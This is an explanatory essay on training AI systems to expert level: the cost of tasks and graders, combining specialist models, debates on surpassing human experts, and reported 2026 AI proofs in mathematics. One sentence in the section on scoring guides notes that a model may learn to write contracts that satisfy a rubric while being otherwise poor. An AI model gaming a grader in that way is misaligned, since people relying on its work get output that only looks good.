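Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the computing for one training run costs $480 per task, assuming 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and a price of $15 per million tokens. They expected developers to use each task in about five runs, bringing the total to $2,400. Their company sells such tasks, so it benefits if developers believe that good ones are worth paying for. The estimate was also a forecast, and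 at the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they were seeing in August 2025, one run would cost $96 per task.

If chip design needs 1,000 tasks and one environment, the bill looks roughly like this:

| Item | Published estimate | Cost for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | $20,000–$300,000 | $20,000–$300,000 |
| Tasks with graders | $200–$2,000 each | $200,000–$2 million |
| Computing for one run | $480 per task | $480,000 |
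| Total | | $0.7–2.8 million |

The number of tasks is a guess, and the cost depends heavily on it. Wu and colleagues used at least 10,000 examples in every field, but they could draw on existing collections. At $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 new tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million.

Hiring a chip designer for a year costs much less than any of these totals, so training makes little sense if the company wants one designer for one product. The cost per designer becomes small if the company wants the work of a thousand designers, or if an AI developer can sell the skill to hundreds of companies.

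The time divides in a similar way. Verma describes leading published runs of this kind as using dozens of chips for about two weeks, so the computing could fit into the company's month. Writing the tasks might take longer, because Erdil and colleagues expect the best ones to come from full-time experts who spend months on them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that AI developers outsource much of the building of environments because it can be slow for them. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data supplier Mercor describes assembling teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers for the work. Barber and Denain found that managing experts and checking their work is harder than recruiting them, partly because some contractors may quietly get a language model to write the tasks.

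Even building a good test takes a lot of labour. GDPval, a test of professional work, covers 44 occupations with 30 tasks each. According to Epoch AI, a research group, about five experts contributed to each task, and people and language models reviewed the tasks several times. Training a model for those occupations would probably take many more tasks than testing it.

A doctor in the United States usually spends eight years at university and at least three more in hospital training. Training a model takes weeks or months, even with the preparation included, but the model practises far more than any student could. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model. Models also benefit from the long education of the people who write their tasks. "On demand" is therefore a fair description when the tasks already exist. For a new field,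 people first have to write the tasks, and then the model can learn from them quickly.

### Which fields give usable feedback

The company's needs cover most of the range. Much of chip design has fast, cheap feedback, because a simulator can test a circuit in software. Mathematics and programming are similar, and were the first fields where developers widely used this kind of training. Barber and Denain's interviewees now expect its use to grow rapidly in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, where a program can often check the finished file. Even in programming, code can pass every test and still lack qualities that professionals care about, such as being well organised and easy to maintain.

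Training a model in virology is harder because its answers have to be checked by experiment. Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the cost of one run of a gene-sequencing machine at thousands of dollars. If each of their 25,600 attempts at a problem had needed a $1,000 experiment, the experiments would have cost $25.6 million, compared with about $500 for the computing. A virus may also take days to grow in a dish, however quickly the model proposes the next experiment.

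Researchers can replace some experiments with calculations. In the gene-data problem, the grader hid part of an existing set of measurements and checked how well the cleaned-up remainder matched the hidden part. This is quick, but Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores on such measures may not lead to new biological findings. The company could train its model to analyse virus data this way, but training it to choose good experiments would be much harder.

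Running the company, Ngo's example of a job with too little data, is harder still, because it is a problem for the update formula as well as for the budget. Comparing 64 strategies would take 64 copies of the company, all starting from the same position in the same market, but the company gets only one attempt. The mean of a group of one is that attempt's own reward, so the advantage is zero whether the company thrives or goes bankrupt. Its directors might also disagree about whether a good year came from good decisions or a weak competitor.

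A simulated business would let a model make repeated attempts, and Erdil and colleagues suggest mock online shops as a future training task. A model could learn a lot about stock and prices from such a simulation, but much less about a real company's staff or competitors unless they were simulated realistically.

### Scoring guides and AI graders

Contract law lies in between. No program can check whether a contract is good, but experienced lawyers can often tell a good draft from a bad one long before a court tests it. They can write down what they look for in a scoring guide, or rubric. For the sensor contract, the rubric might include questions such as whether the company can change the design if the virus mutates, and who would pay for the change. A second language model then grades each draft against the rubric, and the update works as before.

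Training with an AI grader can work. *DeepSeekMath* used one, and the resulting model answered 88.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. But that grader had learned from automatic judgments of whether answers were right. In contract law, the judgments have to come from lawyers, who may disagree. The guide will also leave out whatever its writers didn't think of, and a model may learn to write contracts that satisfy the guide but are otherwise poor.

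Barber and Denain list AI graders with rubrics among the usual tools but don't report how much models improve with them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave fields without an automatic check to future work. There is therefore much less evidence that rubrics can bring a model to expert level in law or management than there is for training in mathematics and code.

A model can also be trained without a grader, by imitating good work. According to Barber and Denain, this is more practical when good examples are easy to produce and reliable grading is hard. A law firm's best contracts could serve as the examples, although a model that only imitates them may struggle to do better than the lawyers who wrote them. A supervisor could also correct the model in words. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to turn such comments directly into changes to an adapter. This needs no score and is closer to how a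 senior lawyer trains a junior one, but the supervisor still has to notice the mistake.

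## Can one system hold many specialisms at full strength?

Suppose the medical company has trained fifty copies of its model, each in a different field. The skills are now spread across fifty separate models, and the one trained in virology is still weak on contracts. The argument's third premise requires one system to have all of these skills.

"Full strength" means that the system does as well in each field as the copy trained for that field alone. This is more than the argument needs. If the chip-design copy is clearly better than an experienced designer, a combined system could lose a little of that skill and still be at expert level. A small loss would matter, though, if the copy had only just reached expert level.

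### Four ways to combine skills

The company could train one model on all the exercises together instead of training separate copies, so that each batch mixes exercises on circuits with exercises on contracts. It then has to decide how much practice each field gets, because on a fixed budget more practice in chip design means less in virology.

If the copies already exist, the cheapest option is to add them up. Every copy started from the same base model, so the company can subtract the base weights from a copy's weights to see exactly what training changed. It then adds the changes back to the base:

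merged weights = base weights + *λ* × (sum of the specialists' changes)

where *λ* is a number that the company chooses. Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the virology copy and 0.48 in the contract copy. With *λ* = 0.6, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.6 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.506. The two changes have nearly cancelled out. A model has billions of weights, so the damage depends on how often the important changes collide like this.

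A third option is distillation, in which the specialists act as teachers for a single student model. The student drafts a contract, and the contract specialist then reads the draft. At each word, the specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) × ln(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

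where *p*(*w*) is the student's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible words. If the student gives "fixed" 80% and "flexible" 20%, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%, then *D* is about 0.53. If they agree, it is zero. This feedback covers every word, whereas a pass or fail covers the whole contract, so the student can learn quickly. But it only rewards agreement with the teacher, so nothing pushes the student to do better than the teacher.

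Finally, the company can keep the specialists apart and use a router to send each question to one of them. Every specialist then keeps its full strength, if the router chooses correctly. But some questions belong to two fields and appear to belong to only one. A router would presumably send the sensor contract to the contract copy, which might not account for how fast the virus mutates.

Routing can also be much finer, changing from word to word. The biology memory attached to *Intern-S2-Preview* runs alongside the general model, and at each word a small router gives the memory a weight *λ* between 0 and 1. The final prediction is (1 − *λ*) times the general model's plus *λ* times the memory's, so a single sentence can draw on both. Freezing the general model protects its other skills.

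### How much skill survives

Wu and colleagues compared the first three methods in August 2026, using the same five sets of exercises and, where a method needed them, the same specialists. These are the results for the larger of their two models, in per cent:

| | Competition maths | Science | Coding | Following instructions | Using tools | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
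| Base model | 14.6 | 46.0 | 43.0 | 25.9 | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Five separate specialists | 39.9 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Changes added up | 43.3 | 54.4 | 50.9 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
| Trained together | 47.2 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| Distilled into one student | 41.0 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 53.2 |

On average, one model did about as well as five specialists, but there were large differences in some fields. The model trained on everything together beat the mathematics specialist by 7.3 points on this competition, despite practising on fewer mathematics problems (about 25,800, against 38,400). It scored 4.9 points below the instruction-following specialist. With the smaller model, that shortfall was 9.2 points, and the advantage in mathematics almost disappeared.

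Distillation lost less in the fields where the other methods did badly, but it didn't beat its teachers on average. It also took the most computing time overall, with 4,670 GPU-hours to train the five specialists and another 899 to distill them (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Training on everything together took 3,138 in total. Adding up the changes took a few minutes once the specialists were trained.

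Combining the skills made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but none of the methods clearly enabled it to solve new ones. Wu and colleagues gave the smaller model up to 32 attempts at each competition problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The combined models did better on the first attempt, but the base model had caught up by 32 attempts. The test covered only mathematics, so it couldn't show whether a combined model does better on problems that need several fields at once.

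### When one field helps or harms another

Training a model in one field can lower its performance in another (interference) or raise it (transfer). Wu and colleagues found both. Training on mathematics raised the science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did. But training the smaller model to follow instructions lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points, and the loss grew as training continued.

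*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss in its tests of models that work with both images and text. The base model scored 51.3 at finding the right place on a computer screen, but only 15.9 after specialised training in science and mathematics. If a company trained a model in chip design and then moved straight on to contract law, the model could lose much of its skill in chip design, and the company might not notice unless it kept testing that skill.

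Interference between tasks can also hold back a model that trains on all of them at once. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a "seesaw" in which improving one image task made another worse. The tasks conflict because creating an image from scratch rewards variety, while editing one requires leaving most of it unchanged. The team trained separate specialists for the conflicting tasks, then distilled them into one model.

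To see why some fields are compatible, Wu and colleagues treated each specialist's weight change as an arrow in a high-dimensional space and compared the arrows' directions at one middle layer of the network. A cosine of 1 means two arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Mathematics and science had a cosine of 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. Every pair that included instruction following or tool use had a cosine within 0.0023 of zero. Fields with more closely aligned arrows also tended to help each other more.

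Even the most closely related arrows were almost at right angles, which helps explain why simply adding them works. But being nearly at right angles doesn't guarantee that two skills won't interfere. The arrows for instruction following and tool use were nearly at right angles, and training in one skill still harmed the other.

A specialist's lost skills can return when its changes are merged with those of other specialists. Chang and colleagues' science specialist was very bad at using screens, but the merged model that included it scored 77.0 on that skill, close to the best specialist's 79.7. Interference during training is therefore not enough to predict how good the combined system will be.

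### Reducing the losses

Adding up specialists' changes can fall short on the hardest problems. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) added up the changes from a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist built from the same small model. The summed model scored 34.2% on a mathematics competition, against 39.2% for the mathematics specialist in the same number format. The competition had only 30 problems, with four attempts at each, so the gap was six correct answers out of 120 (41 against 47). On easier tests, the summed model kept up with both specialists.

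Plain addition applies the coding changes even when the model is doing mathematics. Yang and colleagues instead looked for weights that would reproduce each specialist's behaviour on the inputs which that specialist normally meets. For each layer, they chose the table of weights *W* that minimises

Σ average of ‖*Wx* − *W*ₛ*x*‖²

where *W*ₛ is specialist *s*'s table and *x* is an input that the layer receives while specialist *s* reads its own answers. The sum covers all the specialists. This problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no further training. If two specialists' inputs have no directions in common, the solution can match both perfectly.

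The first version scored 34.2%, the same as plain addition, because 19 of the mathematics specialist's 256 practice answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. These answers were so long that they dominated the calculation, and the combined model was largely copying this repetition. Without them, it scored 40.0%.

The final version averaged 61.1% over seven mathematics and coding tests, against 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist. The higher average is useful for someone who wants one model, but it mostly reflects how weak each specialist is outside its own field. Each specialist still beat the final version in its own field, by 1.7 points in mathematics and about 1.9 in coding. The procedure took about ten GPU-hours.

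Chang and colleagues combined five specialist models by merging them and then using distillation. The specialists covered science and mathematics, general questions about images, documents, computer screens, and understanding physical surroundings. The base model scored 58.1, and a model equal to the best specialist in every field would have scored 70.9. Averaging the specialists' changes to the base model, with no further training, gave a score of 67.6. A short round of distillation raised this to 69.8, so the two steps together achieved about 92% of the possible gain.

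The combined model trailed the best specialist by 1.4 to 1.9 points in four fields. In the fifth, understanding physical surroundings, it scored 57.1 to the specialist's 56.0. Some of the other specialists were better at parts of that field, and the combined model kept their strengths. Training for longer didn't close the remaining gaps. Its average score levelled off after 50 updates, even though it kept getting closer to the specialists by the measure used in training.

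### From five fields to fifty

Large developers already use this approach. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) described training separate specialists in six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work (carrying out a task over many steps, often with tools), agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model. According to DeepSeek, a model trained on these examples was only slightly worse than the specialists, and a further round of reinforcement learning effectively removed the gap.

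This is an older kind of distillation, in which the student is trained on the teachers' finished answers. Training the student on its own attempts seems to work better. Chang and colleagues' merged model scored 69.8 when trained that way and 68.6 when trained on fixed teacher answers.

*Intern-S2-Preview*'s developers used only two teachers, one for reasoning and one for agent work. In their preliminary tests, using many narrower teachers took far more resources and brought limited extra benefit. That result comes from their own setting, and narrower teachers might be more valuable in fields that have less in common than the sciences do. Still, it suggests that the medical company could start with one specialist for laboratory sciences and another for engineering, then see whether anything is missing before deciding to train fifty.

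These experiments combined between two and six specialists, but the argument depends on a system that can hold fifty or five hundred, and the small losses may not stay small. If the company added up changes that were equally long and at right angles to each other, the other four specialists' changes in a group of five would together be √4, or two, times as long as any one specialist's own change. In a group of fifty, they would be √49, or seven, times as long. The fiftieth skill wouldn't necessarily be lost, since a change in an unrelated direction may do little harm, but a good result with five specialists is weak evidence about fifty.

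The company could fall back on routing, which doesn't get worse in this way. Fifty adapters on one base model take up little space, and adding another doesn't change the others. But routing is weak on jobs that need several specialists at once, which the combination route depends on.

### Must a specialist always win?

Goldfeder and colleagues think specialists will keep beating generalists, for reasons that go beyond current methods. They appeal partly to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

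The theorem compares search methods, which look for a good solution by trying one possibility after another. It states that all methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well on average across all possible problems, with each problem counted equally.

Suppose the company has three sensor designs, and each one either works or fails. There are 2³ = 8 patterns of success and failure. Whichever design an engineer tests first, it works in four of the eight patterns. If it fails, four patterns remain, and whichever design the engineer tests next works in two of them. So an engineer using any method finds a working design within two tests in six of the eight patterns. Choosing the order cleverly can't improve on this, because in the full set of patterns the engineer learns nothing about the other designs when one fails.

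With real sensors, if a design fails because its battery is too weak, another design with the same battery will probably fail too. An engineer who knows this will do better than one who picks designs at random. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the engineer's method does worse on imaginary problems where weak batteries are an advantage.

Almost all the problems in the theorem's average are of this imaginary kind. If a million designs are each marked as working or failing, fewer than one in 500 of the possible lists of marks have a description at least ten bits shorter than the list itself. The rest have essentially no pattern for anyone to learn. The problems that people care about come from the tiny fraction with patterns, and many of them share structure, such as cause and effect, arithmetic and human language. One learner could be good at all of them and do worse only on problems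 that nobody has.

The theorem applies to specialists too. Averaged over all possible problems, a method designed for proteins is no better than any other. A system that uses the best protein method for proteins and the best laundry method for laundry matches both specialists without contradicting the theorem.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly against definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task, and it is a reasonable objection to those definitions. They also draw the weaker conclusion that a learner needs assumptions that fit its problems. This is true, but it does not settle how many professions the same assumptions can fit.

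### Limited capacity

Their argument from limited resources is more practical. A model has a fixed number of weights and a developer has a fixed budget, so a system that uses all of these resources for proteins should do better at that task than one that uses half of them for laundry.

This is hard to dispute if the two systems have equal budgets and the fields have nothing in common. But fields often overlap, so practice in one is partly practice in the other. Wu and colleagues' jointly trained model beat the mathematics specialist despite less practice in mathematics, which shouldn't happen if learning one field only takes capacity away from the others.

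Space may not be very scarce. Fifty of the smallest adapters that Thinking Machines tested would add about 150 million weights, or less than 2% of an eight-billion-weight model. A field new to the model could take up much more space, but a developer can build a bigger model if customers in fifty fields share the cost.

Limited practice is probably the more serious constraint. In the mixed training, only 19% of the exercises were for instruction following. The other exercises helped little with that skill, so progress depended mostly on how many instruction-following exercises the model had seen. If the company divides a fixed budget among fifty unrelated fields, each will get about a fiftieth of the practice, and even an enormous network won't make up for that.

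Goldfeder and colleagues also point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structures with a design and training data chosen for that one task. This shows that specialising can be an excellent way to make a breakthrough. It doesn't rule out a general system catching up later, because the first system to solve a problem isn't necessarily the best possible one.

They allow that a system that does many jobs might match the specialists if it becomes specialised internally, with different parts handling different tasks. Many current models, including Chang and colleagues' base model, already do something like this. These "mixture of experts" models send each piece of text through only some of their parts, although those parts needn't correspond to human professions.

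With that exception, much of the disagreement is about what to call the result. If one product contains fifty specialised parts and reliably uses the right ones, Goldfeder and colleagues can call it a team of specialists, and Patel can call it one mind that does every job. The name presumably wouldn't matter to the medical company. The argument depends on whether the parts can share knowledge when a job needs several of them.

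### Contests between general and specialised systems

Programming competitions provide an unusually clear comparison. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers also designed a procedure for the contest, in which the system wrote thousands of candidate programs per problem, grouped similar ones and chose which to submit.

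Specialisation improved o1's rating on Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers. The extra training raised it from 1673 to 1807, and the contest procedure raised it to 2214. An early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, then reached 2724 without any procedure designed for the contest.

The Olympiad results followed the same order. Under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about average for the human contestants. It reached the gold-medal standard only when allowed 10,000 submissions. The newer model, o3, scored about 396 points and reached gold within the normal limit.

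The specialised system, which used a specially designed contest procedure, beat the general model of its own generation, but the next general model, o3, overtook it. This doesn't show that generality beats specialisation at equal strength, because OpenAI had trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, including on programming.

Protein design is a harder test for a general model because it is further from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a specialised model the company built for this task and trained on protein data with added information about evolution and function. It also warns that computer tests of such models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

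In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory results for new proteins that its general-purpose models had designed by reasoning and writing code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets tested. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarises a news report in *Nature*.

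This counts against the idea that only a protein specialist can design proteins. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result is better evidence that a general model like GPT-6.2 can direct specialised models than that it can replace them. It is also hard to say whether 11% is good without knowing how a specialised system would do on the same five targets.

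Specialised models still outscore general ones in some direct comparisons. DeepSeek trained a variant of V3.2, called Speciale, only on reasoning tasks. Speciale scored 99.2% on a difficult mathematics competition, against 92.5% for the standard model, although its answers were much longer. In April 2026, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on a test of biological data analysis, against 73.2% for the general model GPT-5.4.

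Specialists' leads range from about two points to several hundred rating points. A specialist can lose its lead when a better general model comes out. A developer that can specialise quickly is well placed either way, because it can repeat the training on each new general model. The medical company will therefore need to renew its fifty specialisms regularly, but the exercises and graders it paid for may outlast any of the models trained on them.

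## Can a system surpass the experts it learned from?

The depth route requires an AI that is better than the best human expert in some field. But a model that learns to write contracts by predicting what lawyers wrote would seem to write, at best, as well as a good lawyer. If the medical company's model can only match the experts it learned from, the depth route fails, even if the model is trained in more fields.

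*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that perfectly copies a group of experts can't outscore the best of them on average. If the experts all answer the same kinds of question and the model gives each answer exactly as often as the group does, its average score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's. To do better, the model has to depart from faithful copying. It could average out the experts' individual mistakes, follow whichever expert is best on each question, or practise against a check that doesn't depend on human examples.

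### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three lawyers each judge whether a clause is enforceable. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such lawyers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be right more often than any of the lawyers it learned from.

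The gain depends on the lawyers making different mistakes. If they all learned the same wrong rule at law school, they get the same clauses wrong, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. In an intermediate case, every lawyer gets the same 20% of clauses wrong and is right on 87.5% of the rest, so each still scores 70%. A majority vote of three lawyers then scores 76.6%, and adding more lawyers cannot raise the score above 80%. Voting can also reduce accuracy. On yes-or-no questions that each lawyer gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

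A language model can approximate a majority vote through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer about as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely answer. If 60% of lawyers would word a clause correctly and the rest would make various mistakes, the model gets it wrong 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost never near zero.

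Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can surpass the players it learned from. They trained small language models on the written moves of human games, drawn from about a billion on the website Lichess. The models never saw a board or the rules. Each model learned only from players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get its own rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

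The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. The higher-rated group's moves varied less, so averaging had less to remove. This suggests that averaging would struggle to surpass the best experts, who presumably make few random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

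### Following the right expert

Lawyers know more about contracts than virologists do, so a model that learns from both should give more weight to what the lawyers say about contracts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when a model learns which experts to follow. They made up many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts wrote.

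The first experiment tested averaging. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. After training on 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the right one was still usually the most common. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among experts this bad would fail.

Abreu and colleagues then divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a specialism. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. More generally, people who are better on a question should also tend to write more about it. Most legal writing probably meets this condition, because lawyers do most of it. The condition could fail for vaccine law in a pandemic, when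 almost everyone has an opinion but few people have read the law.

In a harder test, the model had to link two facts, such as who founded a company and where that person was born, when no single expert knew both. It got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. This is a small laboratory version of the combination route. Abreu and colleagues add that their scheme doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

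Averaging and selection can make a model better than any one of its teachers, but a team of people can use them too. Five lawyers can vote, and a law firm can send each question to the partner who knows the most about it. To beat a well-organised team through depth, the model probably has to discover something its teachers didn't know.

### Practising against a check

A simulator gives a good sensor circuit a high score even if no engineer would have drawn it. A model that practises against the simulator can therefore keep improving after it has learned everything in the engineering textbooks. AlphaZero similarly became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used repeated attempts and automatic scoring to produce a chip program that ran faster than the best human entry.

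How far a system can surpass the experts it learned from depends on how its work is scored. If lawyers write the scoring guide, the system can become somewhat better than they are at drafting contracts, because recognising an excellent contract is often easier than writing one. But a clause that is better for a reason no lawyer has thought of will earn no extra marks.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

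Even if every answer is checked perfectly, training can only reinforce solutions that the model has produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training mostly brings out what the base model could already do. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

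The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. Training makes it certain to solve 60% of the problems and unable to solve the others. It now scores 60% however many attempts it gets, so the base model scores higher once both get at least 46 attempts. Training has made the model far more useful but has reduced the range of problems it can ever solve.

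Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues took the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. In later experiments by Wu and colleagues, a base model caught up with the combined models by 32 attempts, which also suggests that the success wasn't luck.

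If this were all that reinforcement learning did, it would not take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, which learned from people. Distillation can add new solutions, as Yue and colleagues found, but only if a stronger teacher model already has them.

One reply is that being able to solve a problem in principle is of little use in practice. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct answer given an astronomically large number of attempts. The number of attempts needed matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole proof once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model will complete the proof about 12% of the time. Training has then put the proof within the model's reach,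 even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

Others replied with experiments. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers reported that, after much longer training, their small model solved some kinds of task that the base model failed at no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that a model can go beyond its base model if developers arrange its practice well. Yue and colleagues had allowed for such results, saying that existing methods fell short of what reinforcement learning could do and calling for more training, better exploration and tasks with many steps.

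The dispute is therefore mostly about how much training is needed and what counts as a new ability rather than a rare one made reliable. For the depth route, a more useful question is whether finished systems can do things that the best experts have tried and failed to do.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good field for testing whether a system can surpass the experts it learned from, because a proof checker can grade a proof without comparing it to how people would have approached it. The usual checker is Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language.

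OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a first batch of results on long-standing problems in August 2026. One of them settled a question in quantum computing. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on that question in graduate school. OpenAI said each problem cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

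A much larger release on 6 October provided better evidence. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published 722 papers on 372 of them, or about 9%. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a system might find by searching through many cases. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

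OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and repaired 14 others. But 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

#### Unique games

One of these was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point gets one of many colours. Each link has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies almost all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks almost all of them. This means that no efficient method can do so unless P = NP. The conjecture implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard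 approximate methods is also NP-hard.

Specialists had worked on the Unique Games conjecture for two decades. Dana Moshkovitz had long been trying to prove it, though many of her colleagues doubted that it was true. When rumours of an AI proof spread in September, three researchers rushed out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

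In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz's first reactions to the OpenAI model's proof. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, which writes information with enough redundancy that a quick test can catch errors. Moshkovitz found neither of the codes that specialists normally use in the proof. The model had invented a new one with a strange recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness". It had also proved the main applications without going through the conjecture.

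The system outdid the specialists at proving the theorem, though evidently not at explaining it. People posed the problem, and an advisory group of mathematicians recommended releasing the results, but there is no sign that anyone contributed to the argument. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI model to piece together its central claims.

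#### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. For decades, nobody had reduced either exponent, and researchers adopted the working assumption that nobody could. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a draft from two years earlier, says the main reason to believe this is that many people had looked for faster methods and failed.

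An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found faster methods for two problems, 3SUM and APSP. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the methods, which take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps respectively. The savings are tiny. For 3SUM on a million numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.011, so the formula gives roughly 1% fewer steps than *n*^2. They matter because theorists had believed that the exponents couldn't fall below 2 and 3.

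The new idea is a faster way to multiply two long, thin tables of numbers, *N* × *D* and *D* × *N*, when only *N*²/√*D* of the *N*² entries in the answer are needed. Calculating those entries one by one takes about *D* steps each, or about *N*²√*D* in total. A method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 calculates the whole answer in slightly more than *N*² steps. Claude modified it to skip operations that affect only unneeded entries, which reduces the total to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps for suitably thin tables.

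People were much closer to this result than to the other one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities, but these had failed. Claude used an older identity, by Arnold Schönhage, that happened to have the right structure. The step from thin tables to 3SUM also relies on connections that researchers had spent years establishing, mostly to argue that such problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, removed its dependence on random choices, and worked out its consequences for many other problems. Claude checked the main results in Lean.

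Later in October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, and the hypothesis states that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal research version of Claude found a faster method, with a Lean proof. The paper's label for the extent of human understanding is "some parts".

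#### What kind of system did this?

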